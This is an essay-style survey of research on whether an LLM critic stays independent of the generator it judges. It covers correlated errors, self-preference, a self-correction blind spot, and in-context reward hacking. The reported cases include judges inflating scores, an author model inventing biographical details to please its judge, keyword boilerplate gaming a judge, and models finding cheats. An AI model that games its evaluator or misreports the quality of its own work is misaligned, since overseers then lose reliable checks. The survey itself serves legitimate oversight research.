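# How sharing context between a language model and its critic affects the critic's independence

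## Generators, evaluators and what it means for a critic to be independent

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. Many systems now call such a model at least twice on the same job. One call, the generator, produces the work, such as an essay or a patch to a program. Another call, the evaluator, scores, criticises or approves it. Papers also call the evaluator a critic, judge, verifier, reviewer or monitor. Very often both calls go to the same model with different instructions. This arrangement is cheap and needs no human reader. Its value depends on the evaluator catching mistakes that the generator missed, which depends partly on how much text the two calls share.

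### The feedback loop

In the usual arrangement the evaluator's comments go back to the generator, which revises the work, and the cycle repeats until the evaluator approves or the system reaches a limit. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, described an early form of this loop that needs only one model, M, and three prompts. The model writes a first draft y₀ from the task x. It then receives the task and the current draft and returns feedback, and a further call turns that feedback into a new draft:

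fbₜ = M(p_feedback ‖ x ‖ yₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀ ‖ … ‖ yₜ ‖ fbₜ)

Here p is an instruction with worked examples, and ‖ joins pieces of text in order into a single prompt. The loop ends when the feedback contains a stop signal or after four rounds. The feedback call receives the task and the latest draft but none of its own earlier comments, while the refining call receives every draft and comment so far.

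Across seven tasks, Self-Refine raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average. In dialogue writing, GPT-4's score rose from 25.4 to 74.6. Maths scores barely changed, with GPT-4 moving from 92.9% to 93.1% of problems solved and GPT-3.5 staying at 64.1%. Madaan and colleagues traced this to the feedback step. On 94% of the maths problems, ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good", although ChatGPT had solved only about 75% of them. If both figures cover the same problems, ChatGPT approved at least three in four of its own wrong answers. When an outside source indicated that an answer was wrong, the gain rose above five points, so the refining step could make use of correct error signals, which the model's own feedback mostly failed to provide.

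Those models are old, but newer ones show the same pattern. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) reports on ten agents that carry out tasks at the command line. The agents tried to check their finished solutions in 99.5% of cases. When a check pointed to an error, the error was real about 93% of the time. But many wrong solutions passed the check, and the agents repaired only about half of the errors they detected.

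### Context, turns and sessions

A model keeps only what it learned in training from one call to the next. Anything else it can use must be in the text of the call, which is its context. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* defines the context window as all the text a model can refer to when it generates a response, including the response itself. For most of Anthropic's current Claude models, the limit is a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

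The model receives the text as a list of messages, each with a role. A system message holds the developer's standing instructions, user messages hold requests from a person or another program, and assistant messages hold the model's earlier answers. A user message and its answer make one turn, and the answer becomes part of the input to the next turn. A session is a series of turns. A fresh session is a new call that receives none of the conversation that produced the work.

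Anthropic describes conversations through its programming interface as "stateless", which means that the developer's program resends the history with each request. The developer can therefore leave out parts of the history, or move a draft from an assistant message to a user message. Much of this happens by default. For example, many models write out intermediate reasoning, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Older Claude models dropped the traces of earlier turns from the history, but Opus models from Claude Opus 4.5 onward keep them in view unless the developer removes them. A developer who asks for a review in the same session may therefore start showing the evaluator the generator's reasoning by upgrading from an older model to a newer one, without changing anything else.

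### What the two calls can share

Every evaluator receives the work it judges. Shared context is whatever else both calls have in view:

- The task prompt and the marking criteria. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, for example, gave an author and a judge the same four-part rubric, with sample essays and sample scores.
- Earlier drafts, from which the evaluator can tell what has changed since the last round.
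- Earlier feedback and scores, including the evaluator's own previous mark.
- The generator's reasoning trace, with its assumptions and its arguments for the choices it made.
- The position of the work in the conversation. A draft in an assistant message looks like the model's own output, and the same draft in a user message looks like someone else's. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, call this an implicit sign of authorship; the bias in their title is a model's tendency to rate the same action more favourably when the conversation presents it as its own.

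A developer can add or remove each of these separately, and experimenters do the same. Pan and colleagues studied in-context reward hacking, in which the judge's scores rise but real quality does not. They ran one model as both author and judge, under two system prompts, and varied how many past rounds each role received.

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and they hold its knowledge and tendencies. When the same model is both generator and evaluator, the two share all their weights, even if the evaluator runs in a fresh session.

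In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect using six small open-weight models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six in a fresh session, with the same prompt and without being told which model had written each answer. After adjustment for how readily each model approves answers and how hard each model's errors are to spot, the odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. Hiding the answer and asking the model to solve the problem again helped little, because the model made the same error or a compatible one in 79% of cases. Five of the models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical images than on general pictures, so the absolute rates will not carry over to other work.

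Text problems show a related pattern. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, giving each verifier only the problem and a proposed solution. They measured the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers a verifier accepts. Among models with post-training (further training after the first, general stage), better problem-solvers had higher false-positive rates on their own answers and those of their model family, but slightly lower rates on answers from other families. Some of that rise may not be partiality, since the few problems a strong model gets wrong are probably also hard to check. But verifiers also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions were closer to their own in wording and content, even when those models came from other families.

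Even different models share some mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The rate was higher when the models came from the same developer, and when both were highly accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a different measure and also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

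### Independence as a matter of errors

An evaluator is independent of a generator when it is no more likely to make a mistake where the generator has made one than where it hasn't. This definition is more useful than one based on whether the critic has a separate session or a separate maker. The results above are evidence against defining independence that way.

Suppose the generator gets 20% of items wrong, and the evaluator gives the wrong verdict on 20% of items. If the errors are independent, both fail together on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of items. Those are the wrong pieces of work that leave the system with approval. If the errors have a correlation ρ, the covariance between them comes on top. For two events that each have probability p this gives

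P(both wrong) = p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

With ρ = 0.5 the result is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12. Undetected errors have tripled, although neither call has become any less accurate. For a hundred items the full count looks like this:

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong work accepted | 4 | 12 |
| Wrong work caught | 16 | 8 |
| Good work rejected | 16 | 8 |
| Good work accepted | 64 | 72 |

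Both evaluators give the right verdict on 80 items out of 100, so overall accuracy doesn't distinguish them. The correlated evaluator may even be more pleasant to work with, because it rejects fewer correct answers, but its false-positive rate is 60%, compared with 20% for the independent one. Lu and colleagues' measure of the practical difference is verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the generator's own accuracy. The independent evaluator raises that share from 80% to about 94%, while the correlated one raises it to about 86%.

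The example's correlation of 0.5 is within the range measured between current models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses and compared their mistakes. The average correlation was 0.21 among ten judges built from five open-weight models, and 0.56 among three recent judges from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Those three were right 91 to 93% of the time and made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The multiplier is that large partly because the judges are accurate. Dividing the formula by p² gives 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p, which grows as errors become rarer. These correlations are between judges, and the correlation between a writer and its critic may be higher or lower.

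The same algebra limits what a developer gains by asking the critic again. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) considers work that must pass several checks in a row. If half of the answers are wrong at the start and each check misses 30% of errors, five independent checks leave 0.2% wrong answers among those that pass. With a correlation of 0.3 between the checks, they leave 4.7%, about twenty times as many. The errors that get past the first check are disproportionately ones the checker tends to miss, so later checks are less likely to catch them. These figures come from a simplified model rather than a running system, but the mechanism is plausible.

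Independence alone does not make a critic useful, of course. An evaluator that tosses a coin is perfectly independent and worth nothing.

### Why anyone shares context at all

A critic that receives only the finished work has to guess what the work was for. A critic can learn from the context what the user wanted, but it can also pick up the generator's mistakes. For example, a user might ask for a program that adds up invoices and mention early in the conversation that the prices already include tax. A critic that sees only the code may approve a version that adds tax a second time, while one that also sees the conversation can catch the mistake. But if the generator misread the remark and wrote a plan that assumes the prices exclude tax, a critic that receives the plan will read that assumption, confidently stated, before it gets to the code.

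Extra context can lower the evaluator's error rate but also raise the correlation between its errors and the generator's, and the net effect can be more missed errors. In the example above, if the conversation halves the evaluator's errors from 20% to 10% but raises the correlation from zero to 0.5, both calls fail together on 8% of items, twice as many as with the less informed critic. Experiments are needed to determine whether real conversations change the two quantities by anything like these amounts.

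Several tendencies can produce such a correlation. Anchoring is the tendency of a judgment to shift toward an answer the judge has already seen, whoever gave it. Sycophancy is agreeing with a person or another model because of who they are or how hard they press their view, when the evidence has not changed. Self-preference is a model's tendency to score its own output above other texts that human readers consider equally good. A developer can reduce anchoring by hiding the answer, and sycophancy by hiding its author. Self-preference may persist despite both measures if the text alone is enough to trigger it.

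In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested whether language models favour their own writing, using summaries of news articles by people, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They showed a model two summaries, one of them its own, and asked which was better. If two models are impartial, their confidence in their own summaries over each other's should add up to one, but the sums were higher. In a separate test, GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on up to 500 examples to recognise their own text better, and self-preference increased as recognition improved. They took this as evidence that recognition causes the preference, but acknowledged that a correlation cannot prove it.

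On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary wrongly labeled as their own when the experimenters swapped the names. The swap made no clear difference on the other set, or with Llama 2 on either. Models were much worse at recognizing their own writing when they saw a single summary instead of a pair. Only GPT-4 could then tell authors apart to any useful degree, and it rarely identified any text as its own. An evaluator in a feedback loop usually sees one draft, so the results from pairs probably overstate how well it recognizes its own writing.

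## Essay editing: one model as author and judge, with the same or different histories

Pan and colleagues' essay-editing experiment, published in July 2024, appears to be the first to directly vary how much history a generator and its evaluator share. One model played both roles, so the conditions differed only in the text the model could see.

### The editing loop

Pan and colleagues started from 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. In each round, a judge read the current essay, wrote comments with suggestions, and gave marks out of ten for grammar and punctuation, depth of reflection, vividness of detail, and style, followed by an overall mark. An author call then rewrote the essay in response. After five rounds, there were six versions of each essay, including the original.

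The judge's prompt described the writer as a college student and required suggestions even for a good essay. The author's prompt required real edits every time. Neither prompt mentioned that the other role was played by a language model. Each rewrite replaced the previous version whether or not the judge preferred it, and the loop could not stop early, so an essay that was at its best after one edit still went through four more.

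Each role saw either one or three past rounds of the exchange, which gives four combinations. Pan and colleagues ran each combination on 23 essays, for 92 series per model, first with GPT-3.5 in both roles and separately with GPT-4 in both. Both roles had the rubric in every condition, so the experiment tests the effect of shared history but cannot isolate any effect of shared marking criteria.

### Three raters for every essay

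Besides the judge inside the loop, two other raters marked the essays, one of them a group of human annotators. Pan and colleagues hired 23 annotators through Upwork, a freelance marketplace. All were native English speakers who had a humanities degree or taught a humanities subject. Three annotators marked each essay against the same rubric. No annotator saw two versions from the same series, so none could reward an essay for having improved.

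The remaining rater was a second copy of the judge, with the same model and instructions. But it read one essay at a time, without the history, and the author never saw its comments.

Suppose the judge in the loop gives 8.5 to an essay that people mark at 7. Comparing its score with the outside judge's can show why. If the cause is that language models give high marks to prose written by language models, the outside judge should also give about 8.5, because it is the same model reading the same essay. If it gives about 7, the extra 1.5 marks must come from what the judge in the loop had already read, apart from random variation.

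With GPT-3.5, the outside judge's marks stayed close to the human marks. The judge in the loop agreed with the human annotators about the original essays, but its marks then rose and stayed high, while the human marks fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation was the only item on which the judge and the annotators both recorded continuing improvement. On the other items, the human marks stopped rising after the first edit or fell in the last few rounds.

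Pan and colleagues printed two series of essay revisions in full. In both, each role saw three past rounds. One series began as a short piece of advice about happy thoughts. GPT-4 as judge asked for personal anecdotes, and GPT-4 as author invented a lonely semester at college. When the judge asked for more, the author invented a best friend called Lisa who works as a lawyer. The marks for style, depth, detail and originality all rose from 6 to 10. The rubric had no item for truthfulness, although an admissions office would presumably object to invented details. The human annotators read each version on its own and could not tell that details had been invented, so their marks may also be too generous in cases like this.

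In the other series, GPT-3.5 edited an essay about leading a school choral speaking team. After the judge's third set of comments, the author returned the essay unchanged, despite the instruction to edit. The judge's fourth set repeated a whole paragraph of the third word for word, followed by a request for more detail and reflection. For the same text, the judge lowered its mark for depth from 9 to 8 and for detail from 9 to 7. Random variation between calls could account for the lower marks. The repeated paragraph looks more like an effect of the history, since a judge without that history would have had no earlier comments to copy.

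### Matching histories

The results for GPT-3.5 depended on whether the two roles had the same amount of history:

| Past rounds the author saw | Past rounds the judge saw | Past rounds visible to both | Judge's marks compared with human marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Clearly higher |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | Higher by a wider margin |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | No significant gap |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | No significant gap |

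The judge's marks were clearly inflated in the rows where author and judge saw exactly the same history. Context length doesn't explain this pattern, since the mismatched pairs saw more text in total than the pair that saw one round each. The amount of shared text doesn't explain it either, since three of the four rows have exactly one round in common and the marks were clearly inflated in only one of those.

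Pan and colleagues attribute the inflation to errors that the author and judge share. The system message sets which of the two roles the model plays. As the conversation grows, that message becomes a smaller part of the input, and the two calls become more like one model reading one text. In the earlier arithmetic, this raises the correlation between the two roles' errors. If the model misreads the rubric, for instance by taking ornate metaphor for depth, it will make that mistake both when it writes and when it marks. The author adds metaphors, the judge approves, and the author adds more in response. Over several rounds, the essay drifts toward text that both roles overrate.

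The author and the judge agree on high marks that the work doesn't deserve, but they don't need to collude to do so. Neither call had any sign that its partner was a model, and they exchanged only essays and comments. Similarly, two students who learned from the same faulty textbook will give the same wrong answer without conferring. Their matching judgments look like collusion from outside, but a developer who searched the transcripts for a secret signal or an agreement would find neither.

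Research on self-preference partly supports this account. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrected earlier measurements for how well each model could judge the items. On a set of maths problems, the correction removed almost 99% of the apparent self-preference, which suggests that the models had mostly been unsure of the answers rather than favouring themselves. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, seven of eleven models still had a significant preference for their own answers, so shared difficulty doesn't explain all self-preference.

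The outside judge was also GPT-3.5, so if the loop had produced essays that GPT-3.5 overrates regardless of history, this judge should have overrated them too. It didn't, which is a problem for the simplest version of the shared-error account. The error must depend on the history as well as the model. A fresh reading catches that kind of error, but it doesn't catch errors that come from persuasive text, which training can produce. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) found that wrong answers from a model trained against its own verdicts also fooled judges from other model families.

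Another explanation is that a judge that sees its own earlier advice gives higher marks to essays that follow it. The printed comments are consistent with this, since GPT-4 repeatedly commended the "inclusion" of stories it had asked for. But this effect would depend only on the judge's history, so the marks should also have risen when the judge saw three rounds and the author saw one. Pan and colleagues found no significant gap there. Either this explanation is wrong or the gap was too small for the experiment to detect.

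### What the missing gaps can bear

The second possibility is a real one. Pan and colleagues call the gaps in the mismatched conditions statistically insignificant, but they don't name a test or give a table of the gap sizes. Each condition had 23 essays. My guess is that the gap between judge and annotators varies from essay to essay with a standard deviation of about 1.5 marks. The standard error of the average gap would then be 1.5/√23, or about 0.31 marks, and a 95% interval would extend roughly 0.65 marks to either side. Under that assumption, an experiment of this size would usually fail to detect a true gap of half a mark.

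The claim about matching also requires comparing the conditions directly. Finding a significant result in one and an insignificant result in the other isn't enough. With the same assumed spread, an average gap of 0.8 marks would be significant and one of 0.5 would not, yet the difference of 0.3 between them could easily be chance. The evidence that inflation occurs in a loop with matched histories is therefore much stronger than the evidence that mismatched histories prevent it.

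Even when the judge's history differed from the author's, the judge in the loop was not blind, because it saw at least one past round in every condition. The outside judge saw none, but it had no influence on the author. Pan and colleagues did not test a judge with no history that supplies the feedback in every round, which a cautious developer would probably choose. Their results make that arrangement look promising for GPT-3.5, because the outside judge gave marks close to human ones. But it was marking essays revised using a different judge's feedback. An author that received a blind judge's comments for five rounds might find weaknesses in that judge that this test could not reveal.

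GPT-4 showed less inflation than GPT-3.5. Its marks were higher than the human marks in the middle rounds, but the human marks rose toward the end. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less prone to the problem. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and a different kind of experiment suggests the opposite. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) let models retry tasks that could only be completed by cheating. The models could see the reward from their earlier attempts, and the more capable models found the cheat more often.

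### A wider definition, and inflation without a long history

Pan and colleagues use "in-context reward hacking" narrowly, to mean the gap that develops between the evaluator's scores and the human raters' scores when both apply the same rubric. They contrast this with a wider use by a different group, Alexander Pan, Jones, Jagadeesan and Steinhardt, in *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024). In that paper, a model revised tweets to increase engagement from a simulated audience, and the tweets became more toxic. The toxicity was a side effect that the engagement score did not measure.

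The definitions call for different checks. If a tweet really attracts more readers, its high engagement score is accurate, so a second opinion on engagement would find nothing wrong, and somebody has to think of measuring toxicity. The invented friend Lisa is arguably a case of this wider kind, since truthfulness was never part of the rubric. The narrow kind also occurs in working systems. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that rewrote prompts automatically to raise a judge's scores. The program found keywords that the judge weighted heavily and made every answer's rationale open with boilerplate full of them. The scores rose even though the boilerplate added no content.

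Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured inflation in the narrow sense on tasks with better-defined answers. Six models translated sentences, wrote text that had to include a list of concepts, and solved maths problems, revising their work for up to ten rounds. Xu and colleagues defined self-bias as the average difference between a model's score for its own output, ŝ, and the true score, s:

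Bias = (1/n) Σ (ŝᵢ − sᵢ)

For translation from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, they estimated the true score mostly with BLEURT, a program that compares a translation with a reference version. Self-bias grew from round to round because the models' scores for their own translations rose without a matching rise in the BLEURT scores. One graduate student also marked samples of the Yoruba translations by hand. On a 25-point scale, GPT-4 overrated its first translations by 8.1 points and its tenth revisions by 14.6. For an early Gemini model, the figures were 9.6 and 17.6. In one example, GPT-4 translated a sentence about mice that were no longer diabetic as one about rats that had developed diabetes. Two revisions left the error in place and mainly changed the wording around it. GPT-4 raised its own score from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score stayed at −11.

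Fluency did improve. This agrees with the essay results, where grammar was the only item on which people saw steady gains. In both experiments, the loop improved the surface of the text, but the judge raised its scores for the work as a whole.

The models in this study shared almost no history, because each step received only the latest output or the latest feedback. The evaluator was therefore close to the outside judge in the essay experiment, whose marks did not inflate. Part of the difference probably comes from a rule that Xu and colleagues added, which kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the version before. This rule inflates scores even when the judge is fair on average. If a first draft and ten revisions are equally good, and each score is the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the surviving version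 is the one with the largest error. Its score exceeds its true quality by about 1.6σ on average.

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, selection increased overrating even without feedback. They had three open-weight models produce several translations of the same sentence and pick the best by their own scores. LLaMA2-7B overrated a single translation by 8.8 points and the one it scored highest out of 32 by 20.9. Picking scores that were high by chance doesn't fully explain the overrating, because the models already overrated their first drafts heavily, before any selection. Low-resource languages may also contribute, since a model that reads Yoruba poorly will miss its own mistranslations with or without the history. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini all improved their translations over five rounds when a separate program that had the reference translation marked the errors instead, although they still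 had to work out the corrections themselves.

### Loops with newer models

There appears to be no direct replication of the essay experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. In the closest modern test, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied open-weight judges of machine-learning research proposals and included six rounds of revision against a judge that kept no memory between calls. They detected no moderate or large gain specific to the judge, though small effects remain possible, and they state that they did not test loops with shared context. The null result would be expected if inflation needs a shared history, but also if newer models no longer inflate scores.

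In Zhang and Yang's main experiment, replacing a judge with its next version did not reliably make it stricter or better, which is a reason not to extrapolate from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to current models. The new Qwen version was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The new version of Mistral Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though it still wrote comments specific to each one.

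*Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026) tests a more realistic loop, in which a separate judge sees only a patent draft, marks it and returns a report. The drafting model then uses the report and the source material to revise. With GPT-5.6 Sol on its fastest setting, the judge's overall mark rose from 5.43 to 6.71 out of ten over four rounds. A plain instruction to improve the draft, with no report, raised it to 6.33, so the judge's comments account for at most 0.38 of the 1.28 points gained. On 22 drafts that a patent attorney also marked, the judge's overall mark was 1.85 points higher than the attorney's, even though the judge had seen no drafting history. The main results don't compare the judge and attorney round by round, so the 0.38 could reflect better drafting, closer compliance with the judge's taste, or both.

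A score from a second model wouldn't have settled whether the essays had improved. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports on a revision loop in which a language model gave the feedback but a program scored the revisions, against checkable instructions or known answers to maths problems. The paper explains that if the judge that gives feedback and the judge that scores the result make the same mistakes, those mistakes register as improvement. No such program exists for essays or patents, which is why the human marks in Pan and colleagues' experiment matter so much.

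Revising work after self-review doesn't always raise its score. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) covers software agents that planned research, ran experiments and wrote papers, reviewing their own work at each stage. Revision raised the scores for research ideas and experiments, but tended to leave paper scores unchanged or lower them. When the agents reviewed each other's papers, some were harsher than others, and this affected scores more than any favour toward their own papers. The direction of self-bias also varies by model. In *RefusalBench* (2025), Claude 4 Sonnet approved 88% of the test items it had generated, while other models approved 97% of them. GPT-4o approved all of its own items, while other models approved 92% of them.

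Newer models still have trouble identifying what needs repair, which is the evaluator's job. In *RefineBench* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro's result after five rounds of self-refinement improved by 44.5% when the model received an explicit checklist of criteria. The checklist specified which elements needed revision but not how to revise them. Shared criteria like these can evidently help a great deal, but they are different information from a shared record of earlier rounds.

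That record doesn't necessarily raise scores. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models mark 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. Sometimes they added a note saying that the text was a revision and that an earlier version had received a certain score, which was chosen at random from below the pass mark of 4. With the note, seven of the eight models marked the same text lower, by 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the essay loop, GPT-3.5 could see its lower marks from earlier rounds, yet its marks rose. Anchoring on the old marks is therefore unlikely to have caused the rise and, if anything, would have limited it. The judge in that loop also saw its own earlier advice and the author's responses to it, which Kapetanovic and colleagues' judges did not.

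## The same content judged as the model's own and as someone else's

The history in the essay loop included old drafts, old marks and the judge's own advice. Narrower experiments keep the judged text identical and change only which message in the conversation contains it. If the judgment changes, the cause must be the text's position or what the model infers from that position about who wrote it.

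### One mistake in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models correct a mistake less readily when it appears in their own answer. Suppose the question is "What is 1 + 1?" and the wrong answer is 3. In the external condition, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer. In the internal condition, the user's message contains only the question. Tsui puts the wrong answer in the assistant message, as if the model had just written it, and lets the model continue from there, a technique called prefilling. In one example from the paper, the model rejected the wrong answer when it came from the user and explained why the answer was 2. When the same wrong answer was in its own message, the model ended its turn without writing anything more.

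Tsui called the gap between the two conditions the self-correction blind spot and defined its size as

Blind spot = 1 − P(right final answer | internal mistake) / P(right final answer | external mistake)

A value of 0 means the model recovers equally often in both conditions, and a value of 1 means it never recovers from a mistake in its own answer. The division accounts for differences in ability, because a model that can't solve a problem at all fails in both conditions, and that failure doesn't add to its blind spot.

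Tsui ran the test on 14 open-weight models that answer without first writing a reasoning trace. There were three sets of problems, ranging from questions a small child could answer to competition-style maths. Average accuracy was as follows:

| Problems | Internal mistake | External mistake | Internal mistake, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 trivial questions | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| 1,313 school maths problems with planted errors | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
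| 448 harder maths problems with errors from real model solutions | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5%. It was similar, at 62.8%, when four of the models worked on logic puzzles and on tracking objects that change places. Most companies don't let outsiders prefill the answers of their closed models, but Tsui could test two from Anthropic. The blind spot averaged 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the trivial mistakes in a user's message, so it was able to fix them, but it corrected only 42.7% of the same mistakes in its own.

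Tsui didn't ask the models to review anything in either condition, so the blind spot measures whether a model starts checking on its own, rather than how well it judges when asked to, as a critic is. A user who writes "the answer is 3" invites a reply to that claim, whereas an assistant message that already contains an answer is a natural place to stop.

The planted errors also make the gap look larger than it would be in ordinary use. Tsui took mistakes that three small models had really made, in maths and on factual questions, and moved them into user messages. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3 to 10.8% of cases, which Tsui regards as a lower limit on the share of its own errors that a model could have caught. Many of the remaining errors presumably came from gaps in knowledge, which moving an error cannot fill. Jin and colleagues' medical-image models had the same difficulty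 and mostly repeated their errors when they solved a problem afresh.

### Where the blind spot comes from

Tsui's explanation is that training data rarely shows people correcting themselves, because they remove their mistakes and second thoughts before publishing. Tsui counted words that often open a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on", in the example answers that developers use to train models after pretraining. In the ordinary collections, at least half the answers contained none, and 95% contained no more than one. In OpenThoughts3, a collection of answers written by reasoning models, the median answer contained 170.

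If that is the cause, starting a correction for the model should help, and it did. When Tsui added "Wait" after the planted mistake, still inside the assistant message, the average blind spot fell by 89.3%. "But" and "However" also reduced it, though by less. Models that write long reasoning traces had a blind spot close to zero, and sometimes negative. Qwen3-14B, which can run with or without such a trace, recovered from 11.7% of internal mistakes without one and 84.3% with one. Adding "Wait" without a trace raised its recovery rate to 86.8%.

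Tsui then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples that included errors and corrections. Over 98% of them had nothing to do with maths, yet the average blind spot on the three problem sets fell by 76%. Part of that fall is an artefact of measuring the blind spot as a ratio of two accuracies. On the trivial questions, accuracy after an internal mistake rose from 13.6% to 61.9%, but accuracy after an external one dropped from 79.7% to 67.8%. If accuracy after external mistakes had stayed at 79.7%, the remaining blind spot would have been 22% instead of 9%. The blind spot shrank either way, which is good evidence that training creates much of the problem.

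As a model reads, it represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers. Tsui also compared these lists at the end of the same mistake when it was the model's own and when it was in a user's message. The average difference gives a direction in the space of possible lists. Shifting Llama-3.1-8B along this direction, toward its state when the mistake is a user's, raised its recovery rate on the school maths problems from 1.9% to 31.4%. This is still less than half the 65.2% it achieved when the mistakes really were in a user's message. The word "Wait" barely moved the model along this direction. So there seem to be at least two routes to a correction, one through whether the text is the model's or a user's, and another through words that usually come before a change of mind.

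Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical account instead. Let hₜ be the model's internal state at token t. The matrix Jₜ = ∂hₜ/∂hₜ₋₁ describes how a small disturbance to one state affects the next, and the product F = J₁J₂…J_T describes its effect over the whole text. The spectral radius ρ of F is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, and it determines whether a disturbance grows or dies away when F is applied repeatedly. They claim that the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ ≥ 1. On their account, a model's own mistake shifts its state, and if the shift persists, everything afterwards looks consistent with the mistake. The model receives someone else's mistake as words, which it can assess from an undisturbed state.

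That last contrast is an assumption that doesn't fit the experiment. In Tsui's benchmark, the experimenter typed both mistakes, so the model computes its states by reading them in either case. The theory also assumes that each token's state equals the previous token's state plus a correction. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, such sums run from layer to layer at a single token, and a separate mechanism, attention, carries information between tokens.

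Petrova and Vejsiu's treatment of "Wait" has a worse problem. They say a word can trigger a correction if its relative strength exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). When ρ is 1 or more, this threshold is zero or negative, so any word should correct the blind spot. They show that "Wait" passes the threshold at ρ = 0.95, but their theory predicts no blind spot at that value. Their proof of the threshold also derives the inequality in the opposite direction from the one they state. Their experiments don't make up for these problems. They report a starting blind spot of 64.5% across four models, the same figure Tsui found across fourteen, but the individual rates they list for the four text models average about 36%. The training-data explanation is much better supported than theirs.

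### Asking for an audit

Unlike Tsui's models, an evaluator is told to look for mistakes. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) came closer to that situation in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. They inserted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into the reasoning a model had written for a problem. They kept the problems on which the model continued for two turns without correcting the step, then told it to audit its reasoning and identify any wrong intermediate result. In the comparison conditions, the same false step appeared a second time, in a user message, a calculator tool's output or a memory note in the system message.

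Nine models worked on maths or logic problems, in twelve combinations of model and problem type with 30 problems each. In ten of these, at least one outside position produced a statistically significant rise in how often the model named and rejected the false step. The largest rise in each was between 23 and 93 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B never identified the mistake in its own maths reasoning, even when asked to audit it, but did so in 86.7% of cases when the claim was also in a memory note. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 53.3% to 93.3%.

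Chen and colleagues tested whether a second copy of the mistake helps just by drawing attention to it. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate by only 6.7 points. They also tried setting the copy apart with brackets or neutral tags that gave it no role. For Qwen2.5-72B, the best of these raised the rate from 16.7% to 40%, and the memory note raised it to 70%, so roughly half of the gain came from setting the claim apart and the rest from its new role. When the prompt gave only a general warning that the model's previous thoughts might contain errors, the rate fell to 3.3%.

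The models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the false step. Chen and colleagues found no significant change when they scored only the final answers, although with 30 problems they could have missed a change of up to 17 points. They conclude that the models can check the claim but have not learned to treat part of their own reasoning as something they can point to and reject. A silent correction may be good enough when a model is solving a problem, but it is no use in an evaluator, whose output is a list of errors.

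Chen and colleagues present their results as a challenge to Tsui's reading of "Wait", but the two sets of results are compatible. In Chen's experiment, a user message containing only the claim worked about as well as one that opened with "Wait", or better, so Chen and colleagues argue that the role matters and the word is incidental. Tsui put the word in the assistant message, so a change of role can't explain its effect there. Both results fit Tsui's finding that the word and the role act separately.

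Models trained to reason at length again had less room to improve. DeepSeek-R1 identified every false step in every condition, and gpt-oss-20B already caught 76.7% of those in its own reasoning. Qwen3-30B, which also reasons at length, was an exception. It caught 53.3% without help and 83.3% with a memory note.

### Rating the same patch in three positions

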